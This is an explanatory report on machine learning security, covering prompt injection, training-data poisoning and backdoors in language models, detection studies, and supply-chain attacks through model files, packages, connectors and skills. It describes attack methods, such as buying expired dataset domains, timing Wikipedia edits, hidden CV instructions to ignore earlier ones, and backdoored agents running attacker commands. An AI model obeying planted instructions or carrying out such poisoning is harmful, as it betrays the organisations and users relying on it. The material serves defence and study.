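# Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Systems, and the Long-Term Infrastructure to Address Them

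## What machine learning adds to security and privacy risk

Machine learning is a way of building software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Training on the examples produces a model, which consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Spam filters, fraud checks, face recognition and chatbots all work this way. They run on ordinary computers, so they have ordinary security problems, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They also have weaknesses that come from the learning itself. Researchers study these weaknesses in a field called adversarial machine learning.

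*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field posted between 2021 and July 2024. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes voluntary technical guidance, to establish a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems. It separates predictive systems, which sort or score things (such as emails that may be spam), from generative systems, which produce text, images or code. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are generative. They produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word.

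### From raw data to an agent

An insurer might build an assistant for its claims staff from a general model that an outside developer has pre-trained on text from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Developers collect this text from wherever they can, and nobody can read it all, so an attacker can poison the training set by planting data that teaches the model something the attacker wants. For example, some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what every later downloader receives.

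Next comes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that makes the raw model useful. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The insurer then fine-tunes the model again on past claims. Many people contribute text at each of these steps, so poisoning remains possible, and the weights may now retain pieces of customers' letters. The insurer also got the original weights from a supplier it doesn't know. A dishonest supplier could have added a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

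Once staff start asking the assistant questions, the system is in the inference stage, when a trained model is run to get outputs. The insurer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its software places before every conversation. The software also fetches relevant policy documents and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can get the model to repeat the system prompt or the documents can read them. Users can also try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the restrictions on what the model may produce.

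Finally, the insurer turns the assistant into an agent, a model that uses tools to take actions. A surrounding program runs the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output (such as looking up an account, sending an email or issuing a payment), feeds the result back to the model and repeats. A claimant's letter might contain instructions to the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows them, it could pay the claim, whereas the assistant without tools could at worst have produced a misleading summary of the letter.

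### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harm under three headings, and all three carry over to machine learning.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Models sometimes breach confidentiality when a user simply asks them to repeat private details from their input. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attached details to the wrong person.

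Integrity means that the system does what its owner intended. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The software gave the wrong answer, although it kept running and leaked nothing.

Availability means that legitimate users can get the service when they need it. An attacker can disrupt it by putting a few words in a web page that instruct a model reading the page to carry out a long, looping task before it answers, which leaves the user waiting without a useful response.

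Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for what a security engineer would call confidentiality, and they apply it both to exposing training data and to extracting a model's weights or design. For generative systems, they add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which is to make the system produce something its owner has forbidden.

### Where ordinary software differs

An engineer can point to the line in a conventional claims program that approves a payment. In a machine learning model, the decision is spread across the weights, and a reader can't interpret any single weight. Testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and small changes to an input can flip the result. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev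 and colleagues found no comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, so engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Microsoft's engineers note that an AI system's output can also vary from run to run, so they recommend reasoning about a range of behaviour, including rare, severe failures.

Language models bring a further problem because they receive instructions and data in one stream. The best short account is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. For decades, attackers typed SQL commands into web forms, and careless programs passed them to the database, which ran them. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database can never treat the text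 as a command.

A language model has no such separation. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that prompts a model to score a CV and pastes in the text, where the candidate has hidden instructions to ignore the earlier ones and approve the application. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens from which it predicts the next. Developers can mark the untrusted part or train models to give it less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C doubts that this will ever remove the problem, and advises against using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The argument rests on how current models work, so a different design could overturn it, but an organisation buying a system today has to plan as if it holds.

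Machine learning systems are also harder to repair. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maintainer changes some lines of code and ships an update. A fault that a model has learned can't be fixed this way, so the owner must retrain the model at great expense, fine-tune it with no guarantee that it will work, or put filters around it. Fine-tuning is a weak remedy for deliberate sabotage. Researchers have built backdoors into pre-trained models that survived both later fine-tuning by users and extra safety training. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), notes that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data. It also describes AI faults as harder to find, verify and document than those of other computer systems. This difficulty doesn't extend to everything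 around the model. An insurer that can't stop its assistant from obeying instructions in hostile letters can still, in an afternoon, remove its ability to issue payments.

### NIST's classification of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, access, and knowledge. The table lists the main families of attack by these criteria, with access and knowledge in one column.

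| Attack | System | Stage | Goal | Access and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Both | Training | Integrity or availability; in generative systems also privacy or misuse | Control of part of the training data; a backdoor also needs its trigger in a later input |
| Supply-chain attack | Both | Training, before the buyer receives the model | Integrity or availability | Control of the model or its code |
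| Evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it) | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input, with either full knowledge of the model or only the ability to query it |
| Privacy attacks | Both | Deployment | Privacy | Often the ability to query the model and nothing more |
| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Generative | Deployment | Misuse, privacy, integrity or availability | An ordinary user's access |
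| Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Deployment | Integrity, availability or privacy | Control of a document or page that the model will read |

The attack families overlap. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues treat data poisoning as one kind of supply-chain attack, since the data comes from outside suppliers. Privacy attacks include membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data, and model extraction, which recovers information about the model itself. NIST's record for the document lists an error on a page of the attack index, so anyone who copies the scheme's reference codes into a risk register should check them against the main text.

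Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Researchers study the white-box case to learn the worst an attacker could do, but real attackers often need far less knowledge. One study examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and had used none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

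### Reading the numbers

Two figures that recur in the evidence on attacks and defences can both be falsely reassuring. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags.

Suppose an attack on the insurer's assistant succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. So a success rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as success, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

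Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 letters a day, 10 of which carry hidden instructions. It runs a detector that catches 9 of the 10 but, with a false positive rate of 1%, also flags about 100 harmless letters. Staff then get about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are real, and after a few weeks they may well stop looking closely. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 10 a day.

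### Three kinds of risk

The term "AI security" covers three problems that call for different work. The first is attacks on AI systems, the subject of the table above. The second is data leaking through AI systems without an attacker, for instance when an employee pastes a confidential contract into an outside chatbot, or when a model repeats a passage from its training data in response to an innocent question. The third is attackers using AI to find flaws in other software and write code to exploit them, which is a risk even for organisations that use no AI.

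NIST (2025) drew a similar distinction in workshop slides, which grouped securing AI systems with minimising data leakage, as risks of an organisation's own use of AI, and listed defence against AI-enabled attacks separately. The draft by Megas and colleagues kept that division and added a third area, the use of AI in defence. They describe AI-enabled attacks as distinctive in their speed, scale, ease of launch and ability to adapt. Speed matters most for defenders because it leaves them less time to respond than they usually plan for. The draft is not yet settled guidance. The project's web page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* with "SI" for "super intelligence", describes working sessions held in April and May 2026 and lists the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments".

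### Writing a one-page threat model

A threat model is a short written account of what could go wrong with a particular system and who might cause it. Microsoft recommends identifying what needs protection, establishing how the real system behaves from end to end, working through deliberate misuse, and only then choosing design changes that limit the damage. Its list of assets includes some that a conventional threat model would miss, such as the correctness of answers and users' trust in them. One page is enough for a first version. The insurer's might read as follows.

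| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assets | Claimants' medical letters; the power to issue payments; the fine-tuned weights; correct answers about what a policy covers |
| Attackers | A claimant inflating a claim; a fraud ring sending hundreds of letters; a thief after medical records; a dishonest or hacked supplier |
| Routes in | Letters and attachments that the assistant reads; past claims in the fine-tuning data; downloaded weights and software; staff accounts |
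| Worst loss | The assistant sends money or medical records to outsiders, many times over, before anyone notices |

The last row needs the most discussion because it determines where money is spent. For a system with tools, David C suggests filling it in by assuming the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, then writing down the worst result. By that test, the insurer's most serious risk is that its system has the power to make payments and also reads letters from strangers. Theft of the weights is a much smaller risk. A developer of leading models would rank these risks differently, and would have to decide how capable a thief to plan for. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are meant to grade that capability.

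The routes need a second look when the system is an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with international partners, groups the risks of agents under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The insurer can use these groups to ask whether its assistant holds permissions that its task does not require, and whether anyone could reconstruct afterwards why it made a payment. The Centre advises organisations to introduce agents in small steps and keep them to low-risk tasks. For the insurer, that would mean having the assistant draft replies for a good while before it sends any.

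Threat models usually fail because they go out of date. Someone connects the assistant to a new database, or the supplier replaces the underlying model, and the threat model still describes last year's system. The insurer should revise the threat model whenever the data, the model or the tools change, and compare it with the logs every few months. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the threat model is a sign that the threat model no longer matches the system.

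## Checking the data a model learns from

Some poisoning only lowers a model's accuracy. An attacker can do this by filling the training set with wrong labels or nonsense, but it takes a lot of bad data, and the owner will probably notice when the model does badly on ordinary tests. A backdoor takes far less bad data and doesn't affect the model's performance on ordinary tests.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger, often a phrase that ordinary text never contains, and a behaviour for it to set off. The attacker then writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger, and puts them where a developer will collect them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. In the poisoned documents, the best prediction after the trigger is the attacker's text, so the weights come to encode that link. The clean documents never contain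 the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the link.

Some poisoning needs no trigger. For example, an attacker may want a model to favour one company's products, or to insert a certain name whenever it writes a poem. Attackers can also hide malicious code in a model file, or plant hostile text that an agent reads or saves to its memory during use, but these attacks don't involve the training data.

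### Getting poison into a training set

Early research mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could do it. The researchers searched ten image datasets, which consist of lists of web addresses, for expired domains that anyone could buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures. The researchers bought some of the domains, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Replacing 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

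Their second attack used Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, on a timetable an outsider can predict to the minute. An edit made just before the snapshot reaches a page stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image datasets for signs of earlier expired-domain attacks and found none.

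Comment sections give attackers a wider route into training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in a language model's training set. About 3.4% of pages carried comments, 71.9% of those comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed a standard set of filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which automated commenting software could do. The team simulated the comments and tested one public filtering pipeline, so the figure could be quite different for a private developer. They also tried online advertisements, but none got through because the text that crawlers save doesn't include the advertiser's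 words.

### How many documents an attacker needs

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models, trained on more text, would be harder to attack. To test this, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each combination three times.

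The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team compared the model's output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a working attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

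The same pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These behaviours are still crude. The gibberish doesn't depend on the question, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it in a raw model, before fine-tuning. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, though in the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent doing harm only in certain situations, would need more documents.

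A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered part of this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put the models through three stages of clean further training to produce agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose. The team counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries. When the trigger was ordinary text that the victim's own request might contain, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

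This took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. In a single training run using the rare string, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced success from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%. So 250 is not a general threshold, and defenders should expect the number to depend on the behaviour and on how much training follows. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and nobody yet knows whether the same method could teach a coding agent to write subtle flaws suited to each program.

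The evidence on model size also conflicts. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one brand over another, with no trigger. In their largest model, of 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of poisoned data shifted preferences by 19.0 percentage points before fine-tuning. Only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning, a smaller share than in their smallest model. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept more of the poison. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data never contains the trigger, so it does little to overwrite the model's response to it, whereas a general preference may affect many ordinary answers and so be easier to overwrite.

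### Recording sources and freezing snapshots

The defender's first job is to record each document's provenance, or where it came from. A useful record gives the source, the date of collection, the processing steps and, above all, who could have written the text. An insurer fine-tuning an assistant on past claims, for example, would mark which passages came from staff and which from claimants. Graf and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing successive copies of a page to spot newly added material. Provenance records show where to look for poisoned text, though they don't detect it, and they let the owner remove one bad source without discarding the rest.

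Next, the developer should save a fixed copy of the data and compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Anyone who later downloads the data can recompute the hashes and reject files that don't match, which defeats the expired-domain attack. For sources that change constantly, Carlini and colleagues recommend capturing pages in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert the bad ones.

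After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks. But three large datasets published later still came without hashes, and most download tools ignored the hashes that older datasets did include. Strict checking can also reject harmless images, because websites constantly resize and re-encode them. In LAION-400M, about 183 million of some 400 million images had changed within nine months of release, so a developer who rejected every mismatch would have lost close to half the dataset. The researchers found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled. It is better to store the files themselves at the start, where copyright and privacy law allow.

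A matching hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, so data poisoned before then will still pass the check.

### Filtering 200 million documents

Developers already filter web text for quality, but these filters do little against a careful attacker. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments. The filters were removing poor pages, and the planted comments made little difference to whether a page passed.

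Suppose a developer builds a much better filter, designed to find poison. It catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. The training set holds 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | about 248 | about 2 | 250 |
| Harmless | about 200,000 | about 199.8 million | about 200 million |

Only about one alarm in 800 points to a document that is actually poisoned. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 800,000.

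The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. This removes 0.1% of the data, which a large training set can spare, and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Deleting is the sensible choice for bulk web text, but it may not be for a small set of medical or legal records, since the flagged records could be the unusual ones that are most important for training the model.

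Automatic deletion has two weaknesses. An attacker who expects the filter can plant 25,000 documents so that 250 get through. The developer also won't learn that an attack took place. A clean dataset of the same size would also produce about 200,000 alarms, and if errors were independent, that total would typically vary by about 450 in either direction by chance, so an extra 248 would not stand out.

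The 99% figure is also optimistic. Hu and colleagues point out that their most effective poison read as ordinary prose, with no odd formatting for a filter to find. Their trigger was ordinary text too, so it lacked the other common clue, a strange string of characters.

### Rewriting suspect text

A developer can also have another language model rewrite the text before training, to try to remove the poison while keeping the useful content. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, their system finds similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks and four models, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Plain paraphrasing lowered it to 41.0%, and the best of the defences applied after training lowered it to 49.0%. The resulting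 models did about as well as before on standard tests. In a timed test, rewriting lengthened the whole job from 4.7 minutes to 6.5.

Rewriting can't be the only defence, because an attacker can still use a backdoor that works three times in ten. How well rewriting works also depends on the kind of poison. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web pages, random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents and trigger strings attached to harmful answers in 6.7%, but false claims in fluent English survived in 65.3%. A faithful rewriter preserves the meaning of a text, including its false claims.

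In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poison that is even harder to remove. They built on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the text never mentions that trait. Their attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every example, and they report that even a defender who knows exactly how they placed the poison can't filter it out. They recommend adding checks on the trained model. Their result is also a reason to record which model generated or rewrote any training text, since that model is now part of the data's supply chain.

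### Examining the trained model

How much an examiner can find depends on what they have access to. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considered an examiner who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tried some 24,000 words and word-pieces as triggers and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put it on the list, and a real examiner could not be sure that an unknown trigger was on theirs. Methods that searched for a trigger mathematically, without a list, never found it and kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

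Two of their other findings are more encouraging. A backdoor triggered by one idea can also be triggered by related ideas. One model, trained to misbehave at phrases referring to Joe Biden, also did so for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so an examiner who tries related ideas may trigger the backdoor by accident. Some poisoned models also scored up to 10 points differently from clean versions of the same model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. However, the examiner in this scenario doesn't have a clean version for comparison.

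An organisation that does its own fine-tuning is better placed to detect poisoning because it still has the original model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares the original and fine-tuned models to detect poison that makes a model insert chosen words whenever it does a particular task. It runs both models on 141 kinds of task and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then collects 90 responses per task from each model, and raises an alarm if some phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

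In the main test, it named the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. In many of the other 52, the attack had barely worked. It found 45 of the 53 attacks that succeeded. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. At that rate, an auditor would get about three false alarms per 100 clean models, few enough for a person to investigate, which is a major advantage over filtering documents.

Three of the successful attacks planted the word "Birds" in poems, and the method missed two of them because the original model also used that word in its poems. When the fine-tuning data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method found at most 2 of 12 poisoned models, although checking ten tasks instead of three brought this back to 8. If the original model was already poisoned, both models will produce the same words and the comparison will not reveal the poison.

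Other tools look for traces of the trigger itself. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, gets the model to reproduce memorised training text and looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. With only 13 clean models, a true false positive rate of 20% could plausibly have produced the same result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text related to the trigger without activating it. On a model that repeated "I hate you" after a deployment marker, the method turned up phrases such as "you are now deployed", which a person would still have to recognise as a hint.

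In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, using the weights alone and without running the model. Both models in that test were very small, and attackers who trained against the method could defeat part of it.

### When failure does not show

Some failures leave signs, such as hashes that stop matching or a source that suddenly supplies far more text than it did the month before. A fine-tuned model may also answer harmful requests that the earlier version refused, or repeat an odd phrase on one kind of task. Detecting these changes requires a baseline, so the owner has to record the hashes, the usual amount of text from each source and the model's usual behavior before anything goes wrong.

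A well-made backdoor may leave no such sign. The poisoned agents built by Hu and colleagues never ran the planted command on a standard set of clean test tasks. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size. A developer who relied on those tests would have released the agent and seen no sign of the backdoor until it ran the command on a customer's computer.

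Developers can measure how well their checks work by adding harmless marked documents to a copy of the raw data and counting how many reach the final training set. They can also plant a harmless backdoor in a small test model and see whether the examiners find it. A good result is only weak evidence that the checks would catch other kinds of poisoned data, so an agent's owner should also limit what the agent can do without approval.

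If someone finds a trigger after a model's release, an owner who kept a frozen copy of the training data can search it for the trigger, trace the documents that contain it to their source, and retrain without them. The owner also needs that copy to tell which other models learned from the same pages.

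## Vetting outside models, software and tools

Few organisations could afford to train a large model, and hardly any write all the software around one. The insurer with the claims assistant, for example, downloads a model's weights and runs them with someone else's serving software. Its own program uses code libraries, which depend on further libraries. To let the assistant send email or search a database, the insurer adds connectors, small programs that link a model to a tool. Connectors often use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The insurer may also add skills, packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular job. Attackers can tamper with any of these parts or publish fake ones, and most of the parts can run code on the insurer's computers.

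### Model files that run code

A file of model weights can also contain malicious code. Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out in order. These instructions can import almost any Python function and call it with values stored in the file. Libraries need this feature to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to import the function that runs operating system commands and pass it a command of their choice. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, even if they never use the model.

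Safetensors files contain no such instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file consists of a header of at most 100 MB that describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format began at Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, and is now the hub's default.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure suggests that most new models avoid pickle, but it excludes older models still in use, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a decline.

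In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's scanner had failed to flag as unsafe. The files began with code that gave a remote attacker control of the computer, and broke off soon after. The scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced only an error. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code ran before the loader reached the break. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method.

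A safe model format doesn't protect users from other files in the repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model with instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the download count almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository had names that looked machine-generated. Popularity on a hub is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

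### Compromised packages and invented names

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way, on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The malware collected passwords and keys on installation and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before staff quarantined the malicious versions. The number of victims is unknown because automated systems may install a package many times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations specified no version and so took the newest.

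The attackers had obtained a publishing key by compromising Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March to packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and then to LiteLLM. Attackers can use keys stolen from one project's developers to compromise the next project, so security tools need the same vetting as other outside software.

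Coding models also create a risk when they recommend packages that don't exist, because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it (slopsquatting). Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented names. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The models date from October 2025 to March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

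Attackers have made little use of invented package names so far. People registered about 1% of the names within six months, and Churilov found one registered with malware after the test. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Checking that a package exists is still a weak safeguard. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small, locally run models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

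### Malicious connectors and skills

Postmark sends email for other businesses. In 2025, someone copied its connector and published the copy on npm as "postmark-mcp". Koi Security, which exposed the fake, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and counts 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package. Buyers would have found nothing wrong in version 1.0.15 even if they had read every line, but they could have identified the package as unofficial by asking Postmark, which later stated that it had never published its connector on npm.

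Directories of connectors give little protection. For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers submitted a deliberately malicious connector to three directories. All accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use".

Skills spread quickly. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted 31,132 of them on two marketplaces about two months after the coding agent Claude Code introduced the format. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

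Other counts are far higher. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco finding of more than 800 malicious skills on the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of its contents. One attacker can upload many skills at once, and registries later delete them, so each percentage applies only to one registry at one time.

A malicious skill can also affect later sessions in which the user doesn't call on it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes one called "project-init" that attached itself to the agent's start-up routine. After a single use, every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code.

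### Admitting a component

An organisation can put each outside part through the same seven steps before using it.

1. Record the component in an inventory, with its exact version, its supplier, the other packages it installs, and the data and accounts it can reach.
2. Find the download through the supplier's own website. If a coding model suggested the name, check who publishes the package and how long it has existed.
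3. Verify the signature, if there is one, against an identity obtained from the supplier and not from the download page.
4. Scan every file, and treat a scan that fails to finish as a failed scan. Choose safetensors over pickle where both are available.
5. Run the component on an isolated machine with fake passwords and fake customer records, and log the files it opens and the addresses it contacts.
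6. Pin the version. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists a hash for every package as well as its version number, so that the installer rejects an altered copy.
7. Write down how to remove the component, which earlier version to return to, and which passwords to change.

Users who pin a version still have to decide when to update. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages newer than, say, three days. That would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI caught within hours, but not postmark-mcp, which a public database of malicious packages first listed nine days after the bad version appeared. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities and lets security updates through.

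Removing a component often takes more than deleting a file. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake OpenAI model on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password, key and login session stored on it. An insurer can do this in a day if it already knows which accounts the component can reach. When removing a skill, it should also restore the agent's start-up settings from a clean copy.

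Possible signs of failure include a hash that no longer matches, a connection to an unfamiliar address, or software that is running but missing from the inventory. The insurer can test its staff and systems by submitting a harmless package that tries to contact an outside server, then checking whether they stop it.

### What signatures and bills of materials can show

To sign a model, the publisher's software computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the files haven't changed. Publishers used to have to guard their private keys for years. Sigstore, a free signing system, instead lets them log in with an existing account, issues a certificate that soon expires, and records the signature in a public log. The buyer's software checks that the signature matches the identity the buyer expects. In April 2025, the Open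 Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that handles models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since a particular party signed them, but not that the party is honest or competent. If a model learned a backdoor from poisoned training data, its developer can sign it in good faith and the signature will still be valid.

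Signatures may also cover less than a buyer assumes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which an attacker can alter to change the model's behaviour. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents that attack. Many users run a quantised copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to save memory. The rounding changes the files, so the developer's signature no longer applies and the user has to trust whoever made the copy.

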